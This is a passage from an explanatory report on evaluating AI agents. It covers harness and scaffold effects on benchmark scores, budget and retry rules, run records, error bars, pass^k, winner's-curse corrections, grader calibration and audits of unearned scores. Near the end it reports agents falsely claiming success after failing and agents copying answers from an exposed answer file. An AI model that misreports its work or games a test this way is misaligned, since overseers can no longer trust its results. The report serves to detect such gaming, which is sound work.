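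| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

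The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so smaller differences, such as those among the Provider Adapter scores, may be noise.

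TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. But the article's headline overstates the harness's role. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%. That score is from the public games, so the comparison is rough, but the remaining gap is large enough that much of it is probably due to the model.

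### Which scaffold to use

Testing models with a common scaffold shows which does best under the same conditions. ARC Prize wants to measure a model's general ability, not the ingenuity of whoever built a scaffold for the task. There is good reason to separate the two. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-made scaffold, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

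But the same conditions don't suit every model equally. A common scaffold favours models that work well through a plain interface, and models similar to the ones its builders tested it with. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that removes that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. Online Mind2Web shows the same problem without any dispute about fairness, since choosing either scaffold as the common one would have favoured one developer's models.

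Letting each developer use its best scaffold instead shows what a model can do with good engineering around it. Customers buying a finished product want to know this. So does a public body testing whether an agent can break into computers, because an attacker won't use a deliberately plain scaffold. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, notes that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, which makes results somewhat harder to reproduce.

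This rule favours developers with the staff and money to tune a scaffold, and it lets them build in knowledge of the test. The gains can be large. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. Strands is promoting its own product, and a single high score can't show whether the scaffold would help with unfamiliar games.

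Reporting both results, as ARC Prize now does, lets readers see how much a model depends on its scaffold. This costs more than reporting one, and it only works if people who quote a score keep its label. Developers will tend to advertise the higher score, as OpenAI did when it gave 99.9% in its launch announcement.

The retailer's choice of scaffold depends on what it is buying. If it is buying a complete refund agent, it should test each candidate in the scaffold the vendor will supply. If it is buying a model to put into its own software, it should use that software as the common scaffold for every model. A vendor's score from a different scaffold is then of little use.

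### Separating the model from the scaffold

With enough combinations, an evaluator can estimate the two contributions separately. The usual tool is an item-response model, which comes from educational testing. There it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question. A version for agents adds a term for the scaffold:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ(model) + φ(scaffold) − b(task)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability, φ is what the scaffold adds and b is the task's difficulty. Working with odds accounts for the 100% limit on scores. A scaffold with φ = 0.8 raises success from 50% to 69% on a task of medium difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one.

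The estimate requires trials in which different models share scaffolds. If each developer submits one model in its own scaffold, the data can't separate the model's ability (θ) from the scaffold's contribution (φ), because adding 1 to θ and subtracting 1 from φ would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Running two models in each of two scaffolds on the same tasks is the smallest design that allows a comparison.

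The equation also assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, which was not true on Online Mind2Web. Adding a term for each pairing, γ(model, scaffold), can account for this, but then θ becomes an average over the scaffolds the evaluator happened to include, and a different selection could change the ranking. In matched comparisons, Bin and colleagues also found limits to how far a result can be attributed to one component. These equations are useful for showing how much scaffolds matter on a given benchmark, but much less useful for finding a model's ability independent of any scaffold.

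### Equal budgets

Agents that differ in speed and price can have equal budgets in only one unit at a time. Suppose that 60% of the retailer's requests are simple and 40% are complicated, and that two agents get 90% of requests right whenever they have enough budget to finish:

- Agent A uses 10,000 tokens on a simple request and 40,000 on a complicated one. At $20 per million tokens, that costs $0.20 and $0.80. It takes 3 and 13 minutes.
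- Agent B uses 40,000 and 160,000 tokens. At $2 per million, that costs $0.08 and $0.32. It takes 2 and 7 minutes.

If the harness stops any trial that exceeds the limit and counts it as a failure, the scores are:

| Limit per trial | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 90% | 54% |
| $0.40 | 54% | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 54% | 90% |

If A's developer then cut its price by 80%, A would finish every request within $0.40 and the two agents would tie, although neither agent had changed. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 did fall by 80% after its release. In their results, Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and token use on 3 of 8 benchmarks, but only on 1 of 8 when they measured cost in dollars instead of tokens.

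Each unit has its own measurement problems. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 50,000 tokens may hold more text for one model than another. Costs depend on the price list, the mix of input and output, and discounts for text the provider has already processed. Kapoor and colleagues hadn't yet included those discounts for one of their scaffolds, so their figures overstate its cost. Time depends on how busy the provider is and how many trials run at once. Kapoor and colleagues left response times out of their comparison because running hundreds of trials in parallel distorted them. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it didn't measure this formally.

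The retailer should therefore limit the resources that will be scarce when the agent is in use, probably money and the customer's waiting time, and record how much the agent uses of the others. It can also run the test at two or three budgets to see whether the ranking depends on the limit.

The evaluator also has to set a limit it will enforce. ARC Prize's testing policy caps evaluations at $10,000 per run, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more. Under a $20,000 cap, four of the Provider Adapter runs would have finished, but none of the Standard runs would have.

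An evaluation also needs a rule for retries. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, lists retries among the hidden costs of agents. They can also inflate scores. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and the harness allows one retry after a failure, 91% of tasks will pass, assuming the attempts are independent. A retry after a provider outage is different, because the agent never had a fair attempt. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when a scaffold doesn't report an error caused by a provider's rate limit, the harness records the error as a wrong answer.

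The retailer could restart a trial at most twice, from a clean state, and only for errors on a list it wrote beforehand. The harness would apply these rules before any grader ran. Trials that still couldn't finish would count as failures, and the retailer would report their number separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also counts as incorrect any task that a model couldn't complete.

Each trial needs a stopping rule, and so does the whole test. The retailer's test ends after 600 trials, even if the score passes 90% earlier.

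### A run record

The run record for the refund test might look like this, with invented values:

| Part | What the retailer records |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Version 1.2; 120 requests, five trials each; list of exclusions |
| Model | Provider, host, dated version and run dates; numerical precision if known |
| Model settings | Reasoning effort "high", reasoning tokens used, sampling settings, maximum output |
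| Prompts | Full text from the task and scaffold, including tool descriptions and examples |
| Scaffold | Exact code version, local changes, and versions of all software libraries |
| Tools | Four tools with their versions, permissions and limits on returned results |
| Context | Whole conversation kept, including reasoning; compaction from 100,000 tokens, with its prompt |
| Environment | Image fingerprint; starting database; clock set to 1 September 2026; simulated customer's model, settings and prompt |
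| Hardware | Two processor cores; 4 GB of memory guaranteed, container killed at 12 GB; 20 trials at once |
| Network | Order database, ledger, mail server and model provider only |
| Budget | Ten turns, $0.40 and 10 minutes per trial; dated price list; treatment of discounts |
| Retries and stopping | Up to two restarts for listed provider errors; 600 trials in total |
| Grading | Versions of both programs; model, settings and prompt used to rate tone |
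| Output | Every trace, final state, score, error, token count, cost and duration |

Names such as "latest" don't identify a fixed image because they point to something different after each update. The image's fingerprint is computed from its contents, so any change to the files changes the fingerprint. A version identifier likewise fixes the scaffold's code, and a lock file fixes the software libraries it uses. ARC Prize keeps a configuration file for each model alongside its open-source test program. An outsider with an access key from the provider can rerun the public games from those files.

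Before relying on the record, the retailer should check it for missing details by asking someone who had no part in the test to repeat 20 trials using only the record, and noting anything they have to ask about.

The hosted model is the hardest part to keep fixed, since its provider can change or withdraw it. The retailer can rerun a small fixed set of requests every month and check whether the results change by more than they usually vary between runs. If the provider withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the trials, but others can still check the grading using the saved traces and final states.

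## Running enough trials and stating the uncertainty

Fixing the whole configuration doesn't make an agent's results repeatable. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds on 80 of the 120 requests and has a 40% chance of success on each of the other 40. Its mean success rate is (80 × 1 + 40 × 0.4) / 120, or 80%. A second agent with an 80% chance on every request has the same mean, but the retailer would face a different problem, because any request could fail, not just those 40.

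### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent's score on either measure is its average over all tasks.

| Agent | Mean success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on 80 requests, 40% on the other 40 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 80% on every request | 80% | almost 100% | 33% |

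Mean success predicts the workload. With either agent, the retailer should expect about 200 of every 1,000 requests to go wrong.

pass@k suits work in which someone can reliably pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can run five proposed fixes through a test suite and keep one that passes. It also suits a public body that wants to know whether an agent can break into a computer, since an attacker needs only one success. It is no use for refunds, because a wrong payout has already left the account when the second attempt begins.

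Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with τ-bench, for work such as customer service that has to go right every time. pass^5 measures how often an agent handles the same request correctly all five times, so it shows whether failures are concentrated in particular requests. For both agents, the chance of serving the next five customers correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, because those customers bring different requests. The first agent's 67% is easy to mistake for that chance. If most of its 40 unreliable requests turn out to be split deliveries, the retailer can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent. Sorting requests this way would not help with the second agent.

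The retailer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to estimate them from the trials. If c of n trials at a task succeed, the unbiased estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If four of five trials succeed, the estimate of pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas also need at least k trials, so five trials per request aren't enough to estimate pass^8.

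In the 2024 τ-bench tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight trials, was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so there must have been a sizeable group of tasks that GPT-4o almost always got right.

### Three standard errors for one score

A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over many repeats of the test. Its size depends on whether the retailer would repeat the test with the same 120 requests or with 120 new ones drawn from the mailbox.

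Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation. With n tasks and K trials per task, the variance of the mean score is:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Here x is a task's success probability, so Var(x) measures how much tasks differ in difficulty. E[σ²] is the average variance of a single trial on a given task. In the refund test, 80 requests lie 0.2 above the mean and 40 lie 0.4 below it, which makes Var(x) = (80 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.16) / 120 = 0.08. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), which is 0 on the certain requests and 0.24 on the others. The average is also 0.08. Three calculations are then possible:

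- For these 120 requests, only the trials vary. The standard error is √(0.08 / 5 / 120), or 1.2 percentage points.
- For all the requests the retailer might have drawn, the tasks vary too. The standard error is √((0.08 + 0.08 / 5) / 120), or 2.8 points.
- Treating the 600 trials as independent gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or 1.6 points.

The last figure is too large for the fixed set and too small for the mailbox, because five trials of one request are not five separate requests. It would be right for the mailbox if every request were equally hard, or if the retailer had drawn 600 different requests.

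A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For the mailbox it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%, whereas the mistaken calculation gives 76.8% to 83.2%. The retailer's mistaken standard error is 42% too small, and errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing that found reported standard errors were 40–60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines.

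The formula also shows why more trials can't replace more tasks. K divides only the trial variance, while n divides everything:

| Requests | Trials each | Total trials | Error for these requests | Error for the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
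| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 480 | 5 | 2,400 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

Quadrupling the trials on the same 120 requests adds 1,800 trials but barely changes the error for the mailbox, which would still be 2.6 points with unlimited trials. If preparing requests took no work, the retailer should run 600 of them once each. But every request needs an answer key and a review, and pass^k can't be estimated from single trials. Running two or three trials on each of as many requests as the staff can prepare is probably a sensible compromise.

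Tasks can also be less independent than they look. If the retailer had written four versions of each of 30 real requests, the 120 tasks might provide little more information than the original 30. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow results within a group to be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), a software library, calculates clustered standard errors from the output of common evaluation programs.

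These formulas are unreliable when failures are rare. The retailer claims that its agent wrongly pays at most 2% of requests that don't qualify for a refund. If the test contains 18 such requests and the agent refuses them all, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But an agent that wrongly pays 15% of the time would still refuse all 18 about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸). To rule out rates above 2% with 95% confidence, the retailer needs 149 different requests without a single wrong payout. This is another reason to draw extra requests of this kind.

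### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

NIST, the US standards institute, gave the two targets names in its February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set. The retailer needs generalised accuracy to decide on a release, since customers won't send the same 120 requests. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work.

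According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. According to the same summary, evaluators often divide the standard deviation across questions by √n, which is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the refund test, that mistake would mean reporting 2.8 points instead of 1.2.

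NIST also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which other sciences have used for a long time. A simple version for the refund test would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ(agent) − b(task), with b drawn from a normal distribution

This is the item-response equation used above to separate models from scaffolds, without the scaffold term and with a distribution added for b. By estimating how widely difficulty varies, the evaluator can predict success on tasks that weren't in the test. Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to those from simple averages, but the confidence intervals were narrower.

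The extra precision depends on extra assumptions: the tasks resemble a random draw from the wider population, their difficulties follow the specified distribution, and trials are independent once the model accounts for agent and task. The refund agent violates the assumption about difficulty. The 80 requests it is certain to handle correctly would have to be infinitely easy, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite, and a single bell curve describes two separate groups poorly. NIST notes that these models offer some ways to check their assumptions. But with one agent and 120 requests, the retailer doesn't need such a model. These models are more useful when many agents take the same tasks, because every agent's results then help to estimate how hard each task is.

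The statistical models also divide the total variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the tested models were more consistent on each question but their accuracy varied more between questions. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, the reverse was true. Similarly, a single trial has variance 0.16 for both refund agents, but differences between requests account for half of it for the first agent and none for the second.

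### How much agents vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations (three models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings per model), for 60,000 trials. The gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is between the best and worst of ten runs, and it would tend to grow with more runs. The standard deviation is therefore a better guide, and it ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

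Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, but their output still varied between runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token, so setting it to zero should in theory give the same output every time. Some variation remains because rounding in the hardware depends on how the computer groups its work. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task were identical for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

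DeepSWE-preview's score also varied widely by measure. In the other scaffold, it had a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a mean of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% in one configuration.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference δ between two agents, if each has a run-to-run standard deviation s, is roughly:

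runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With s = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Papers often claim improvements of 2–3 points from one run of each. These run counts apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the better agent would also score higher on new ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that the spread on SWE-bench Verified applies everywhere. Evaluators should measure the spread on their own tests, particularly if the tasks are long. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found the most variation on tasks that involve several applications, where an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

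### Measuring reliability separately

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider set of twelve metrics. They cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability, and safety. Predictability is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

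The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. It used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench in which an earlier review had found no errors. It ran each task five times. It also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Performance held up well when tools failed, but many models were sensitive to harmless rewording. The models' confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench. The overall reliability measure excludes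 safety because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

Consistency of outcomes remained low for all the models. The formula for it is:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's trials that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With the true probabilities in place of p̂, the first refund agent scores 0.68 and the second scores 0.36.

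This measure is designed to exclude accuracy, so an agent can improve and still score lower. If its success rate rises from 20% to 50% on every task, its score drops from 0.36 to 0. Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency could therefore come from the formula. Using only five trials also overstates an unreliable agent's consistency, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The number of tasks, 26, is also very small. If they varied as much as the refund requests, a mean success rate on them would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The finding that accurate agents can still be inconsistent is well supported, and it agrees with the results on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison of trends is weaker evidence, especially because each benchmark was run with only one scaffold.

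### Comparing two agents

Suppose a new version of the refund agent also succeeds on the 80 certain requests, and raises its chance of success on each of the other 40 from 40% to 55%, so its mean success rate is 85%. If the retailer treats the two scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the 5-point difference is √(2.8² + 2.3²), or 3.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −2 to +12 points, so the new version might be worse.

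But both versions handled the same requests, so the retailer can subtract one version's success rate from the other's on each request, then calculate the standard error of those 120 differences. A request that is easy for both versions contributes a difference of zero, even if its success rate is far above average. The standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval becomes 1.5 to 8.5, which excludes zero. Miller calls this reduction "free", since it needs no extra trials. The reduction depends on the agents doing badly on the same tasks.

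Extra trials also help more here than they did for a single score, because most of the variation between requests has cancelled out and the remaining noise comes mainly from the trials. Increasing the trials from five to 20 would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to about 1.0 points. The retailer can work out whether the test is large enough before running it. With 120 requests and five trials, it has about an 81% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain. It would need roughly four times as many requests to have the same chance of detecting a gain half that size.

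With more than two agents, the evaluator also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so at the 5% level about one pair will appear to differ even if all seven are equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one model to all the scores, with tasks as random effects. For two agents this gives the same result as Miller's paired method, and for larger groups it allows a correction for multiple comparisons.

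### The winner's inflated score

Choosing the best of several scores introduces another error. If ten identical agents with a true success rate of 80% each took the refund test, the best score would be about 1.8 points too high on average because of trial noise alone. Each agent's score is unbiased, but the retailer picks the highest, which is partly due to luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

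Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the effect on public leaderboards with a bootstrap, which treats the existing tasks as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them. For SWE-bench Verified, each sample contains 268 tasks drawn with replacement from the 500. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because a full-size bootstrap can be unreliable when the leading scores are nearly tied. The researchers rank all the entries on each sample and record how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. They then average this excess over 5,000 samples and scale the average down to account for the full benchmark's larger size.

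In a snapshot of 173 leaderboard entries, two agents shared first place with 79.2%, which falls to 78.3% after correction. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The ranking is unresolved among the 13 entries in the leading tier. Corrections are larger on the customer-service tests, which have fewer tasks. The best score on τ2-bench falls from 84.2% to 82.0% in retail (114 tasks) and from 69.0% to 65.9% in airline (50 tasks). In each, five of seven models share the top tier.

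Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. Raising the confidence level from 80% to 99% expands the leading tier from 13 entries to 29. The correction covers only luck in the selection of tasks, so variation from rerunning the agents needs a separate assessment. Selective publication can inflate scores further.

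Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. If the retailer has requests to spare, it's simpler to choose an agent on one set of requests and then test only the winner on another. The second score played no part in the choice, so it doesn't have the same bias.

### When to stop

Testing results repeatedly as they arrive raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Suppose two agents are equally good and the retailer tests the difference after each fifth of the requests, stopping as soon as it is significant at the 5% level. The retailer will wrongly declare a difference about 14% of the time. The easiest protection is to fix the number of requests and trials beforehand and run them all, as the retailer does with its 600 trials.

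That can be wasteful when one agent is clearly better. Medical researchers use group-sequential tests, which have a few planned interim checks and require stronger evidence at each one, so the total risk of a false result stays at 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) presents sequential testing for AI models and argues that the savings often outweigh the drawbacks of repeated checks.

Another method allows a check after every request. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) describes a version for comparing pairs of results. The retailer starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each request:

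new value = old value × (1 + λ × d)

Here d is the difference in success between the two agents on that request, and λ is a stake between −1 and 1 that the retailer sets before seeing the result. If the agents are equally good, each update is like a fair bet, so the value isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The retailer can stop when the value reaches 20, or earlier if the money runs out, without invalidating the result. The retailer has to update the value once per request, using the average of the five trials, because trials of the same request aren't independent evidence.

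*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian rule, under which the evaluator stops testing once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. Bayesian methods update a prior belief with the data, and the updated belief doesn't depend on why the evaluator stopped. But these methods don't by themselves guarantee a 5% limit on false results. The rule assumes that the agent doesn't change during the test and that tasks arrive in random order. If the simple refunds came first, stopping early would overstate the agent's success. Inspect, an open-source evaluation program, can shuffle the tasks but doesn't by default.

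None of these methods saves much testing when agents perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that separating similar models may take almost the full set of tasks. The retailer therefore needs to decide in advance what to do if the budget runs out before it has a clear winner, such as choosing the cheaper agent.

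## Grading results and finding scores that were not earned

The error margins in the previous section assume that graders mark every trial correctly, but they often don't. A grader can misjudge what the agent did. It can also correctly confirm that the refund went through, but credit the agent with the skill of working out an answer that it had found somewhere.

### Programs, models and people

When a successful task leaves a record, a program that reads the final state is usually the most accurate grader. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computer software, compared a program and a language model with human markers on 120 completed tasks. The program and the model used the same checklist. The program agreed with the people on 113 tasks, and the model on 95. Their agreement rates on individual checklist items were closer, at 97.3% and 92.2%, but one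 wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The program could read the exact state of the application, whereas the model had to infer it from what was visible on screen.

Such a program takes time to write but almost no effort to run, so the retailer can check all 600 ledgers. It misses anything the ledger doesn't record, including what the agent told the customer. Agents sometimes announce success after failing, which is the subject of *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), and the program can't detect those false claims.

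Programs can also search the trace, as the refund test does for the identity check. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a checker with eight rules, including rules on amounts, identity and the order of steps. The checker caught every fault of four types but missed every fault of two other types. An extra rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 cases of the agent using the wrong tool, with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. A fixed sequence is probably too strict for agents that reach good results by different routes.

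A language model can grade things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an explanation makes sense, but how well it does so varies widely. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, GPT-5 and a human marker judged whether the agent had falsely claimed success in each of 200 failed runs, and they agreed on 83.5% of them. A simple text-matching program agreed with the human on 91.5%, but the sample favoured the program because the researchers had used its labels to select the cases and left out the ones it labelled ambiguous.

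*PROBE* (2026) reports a much worse result for a model that judged whether agents had broken a policy. The human annotators disagreed on only one case, so the task was clear enough. On the 207 cases where they agreed, the annotators found violations in 20% and the model in 77%. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. For one critical policy, every violation it reported was a false alarm.

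All these comparisons use human grades as the reference, but people make mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true error rate could be from about 14% to 44%. Human marking is also slow. At five minutes a trace, the retailer's staff would need 50 hours to mark 600 trials.

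The retailer can keep its two programs for checking the final state and the trace, and have the model grade both the agent's tone and whether it explained its decision correctly. Staff mark a random sample to measure the model's errors, and look at every trial where the graders conflict, such as one where the payout is correct but the explanation describes a refusal. *AgentLens* (2026) uses a similar mix for coding agents, with formal checks wherever they apply and a review of the whole trace. Reviewers can then see if the agent skipped a check or made a false report, even if the formal checks pass.

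The retailer shouldn't ask a model which criteria a program can handle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models' judgment of this on 73 rules from a credit agent in commercial use, and every model tended to overstate what automatic checks can do. The sample is too small to show by how much. Writing the check and running it on cases with known answers is a better test.

### Calibrating a model grader

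Suppose a model grades whether the refund agent explained its decision correctly. To measure the model's errors, staff mark explanations from pilot runs until they have 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, without seeing the model's verdicts. The counts are invented:

| | Staff: correct | Staff: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 90 | 30 (false passes) |
| Model fails | 10 (false failures) | 70 |

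The model passes 90% of correct explanations (q₁ = 0.9) and fails 70% of wrong ones (q₀ = 0.7). On the real test, its passes come partly from correct explanations and partly from wrong ones. If θ is the true share of correct explanations, the share it passes will be:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, a correction that dates from 1978:

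θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grading model passes 84% of the explanations in the test, the corrected rate is 0.54 / 0.60, or 90%. The uncorrected score was too low because most explanations were correct, which gave the model many chances to fail a correct one. If the true rate were below 75%, the model's false passes would outnumber its false failures and the score would be too high. Its errors also make agents look more alike, since agents with true rates of 50% and 90% would score 60% and 84%.

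The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the retailer has only estimated q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues give the variance:

Var(θ) = [Var(p) + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct explanations that staff marked. If the standard error of the 84% is 2.8 points, the corrected rate has a standard error of 6.5 points and a 95% interval from 77% to 100%. For an agent this good, staff would have used the same effort better by marking about 170 correct explanations and 30 wrong ones, because errors on correct ones matter more. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with perhaps ten of each, to find the right proportions.

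In this example the retailer would do better without the model grader. Having staff mark one trial for each of the 120 requests would take less work and give a standard error of about 2.7 points. A model grader becomes worthwhile when it makes fewer errors and has thousands of traces to grade.

Reusing the 200 marked cases for each new version of the agent would also spread their cost, but it is risky because the grading model's error rate can change between versions. Suppose a new version writes more fluent explanations, and the grading model passes half of the wrong ones instead of 30%. If 70% of the explanations are correct, the old calibration would give an estimate of 80%.

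Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using the same grader calibration for two models can reverse a comparison between them. He measures a grader's quality with J, which is the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a J of 0. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. One comparison that used the same calibration for both models showed the wrong one winning, with high confidence.

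A low J also magnifies every other error, because the correction divides by J. The counts in *PROBE* imply a J of about 0.17, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes almost six points after correction. The retailer should improve a grader like that or drop it. When the retailer compares two agents, it should have staff mark a fresh sample from each. It can then replace the correction with PPI++, which starts from the human marks and uses the model's verdicts on the remaining cases to reduce noise. Fiedler found PPI++ more stable than the correction at low J. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can be biased if the marked cases differ from those in the test, so the sample should come from the test.

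### Tracing a score back to a shortcut

Even a perfect check of the ledger would pass an agent that copied each decision from a misplaced answer file. HackDetect, the audit method with which Shao and colleagues look for such cases, requires evidence of three things:

- *Exposure:* the protocol put something within reach that made the tested skill unnecessary.
- *Use:* the agent relied on it, and this affected what it submitted.
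- *Misleading credit:* the grader rewarded the result as if the agent had used the skill.

Checking whether an agent opened the answer file is therefore not enough to tell whether it earned its score. A score can also be misleading even if the agent took no shortcut, as with the empty submission that received full marks.

HackDetect first works out what the task was meant to test and which resources the agent was allowed to use. It then picks out suspicious events from the trace, and a language model judges each one against the three requirements. The model can read the saved files but can't run anything or change the score. Because ordinary actions, such as reading project files, often look suspicious, the model has to cite the events, files and grading records behind its verdict. A further check rejects citations of evidence that doesn't exist.

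If there is a comparable score without the shortcut, the audit also calculates the gap:

G = S(with shortcut) − S(without shortcut)

If the refund agent scored 0.90 with the answer file in reach and 0.75 after the retailer removed it, G would be 0.15.

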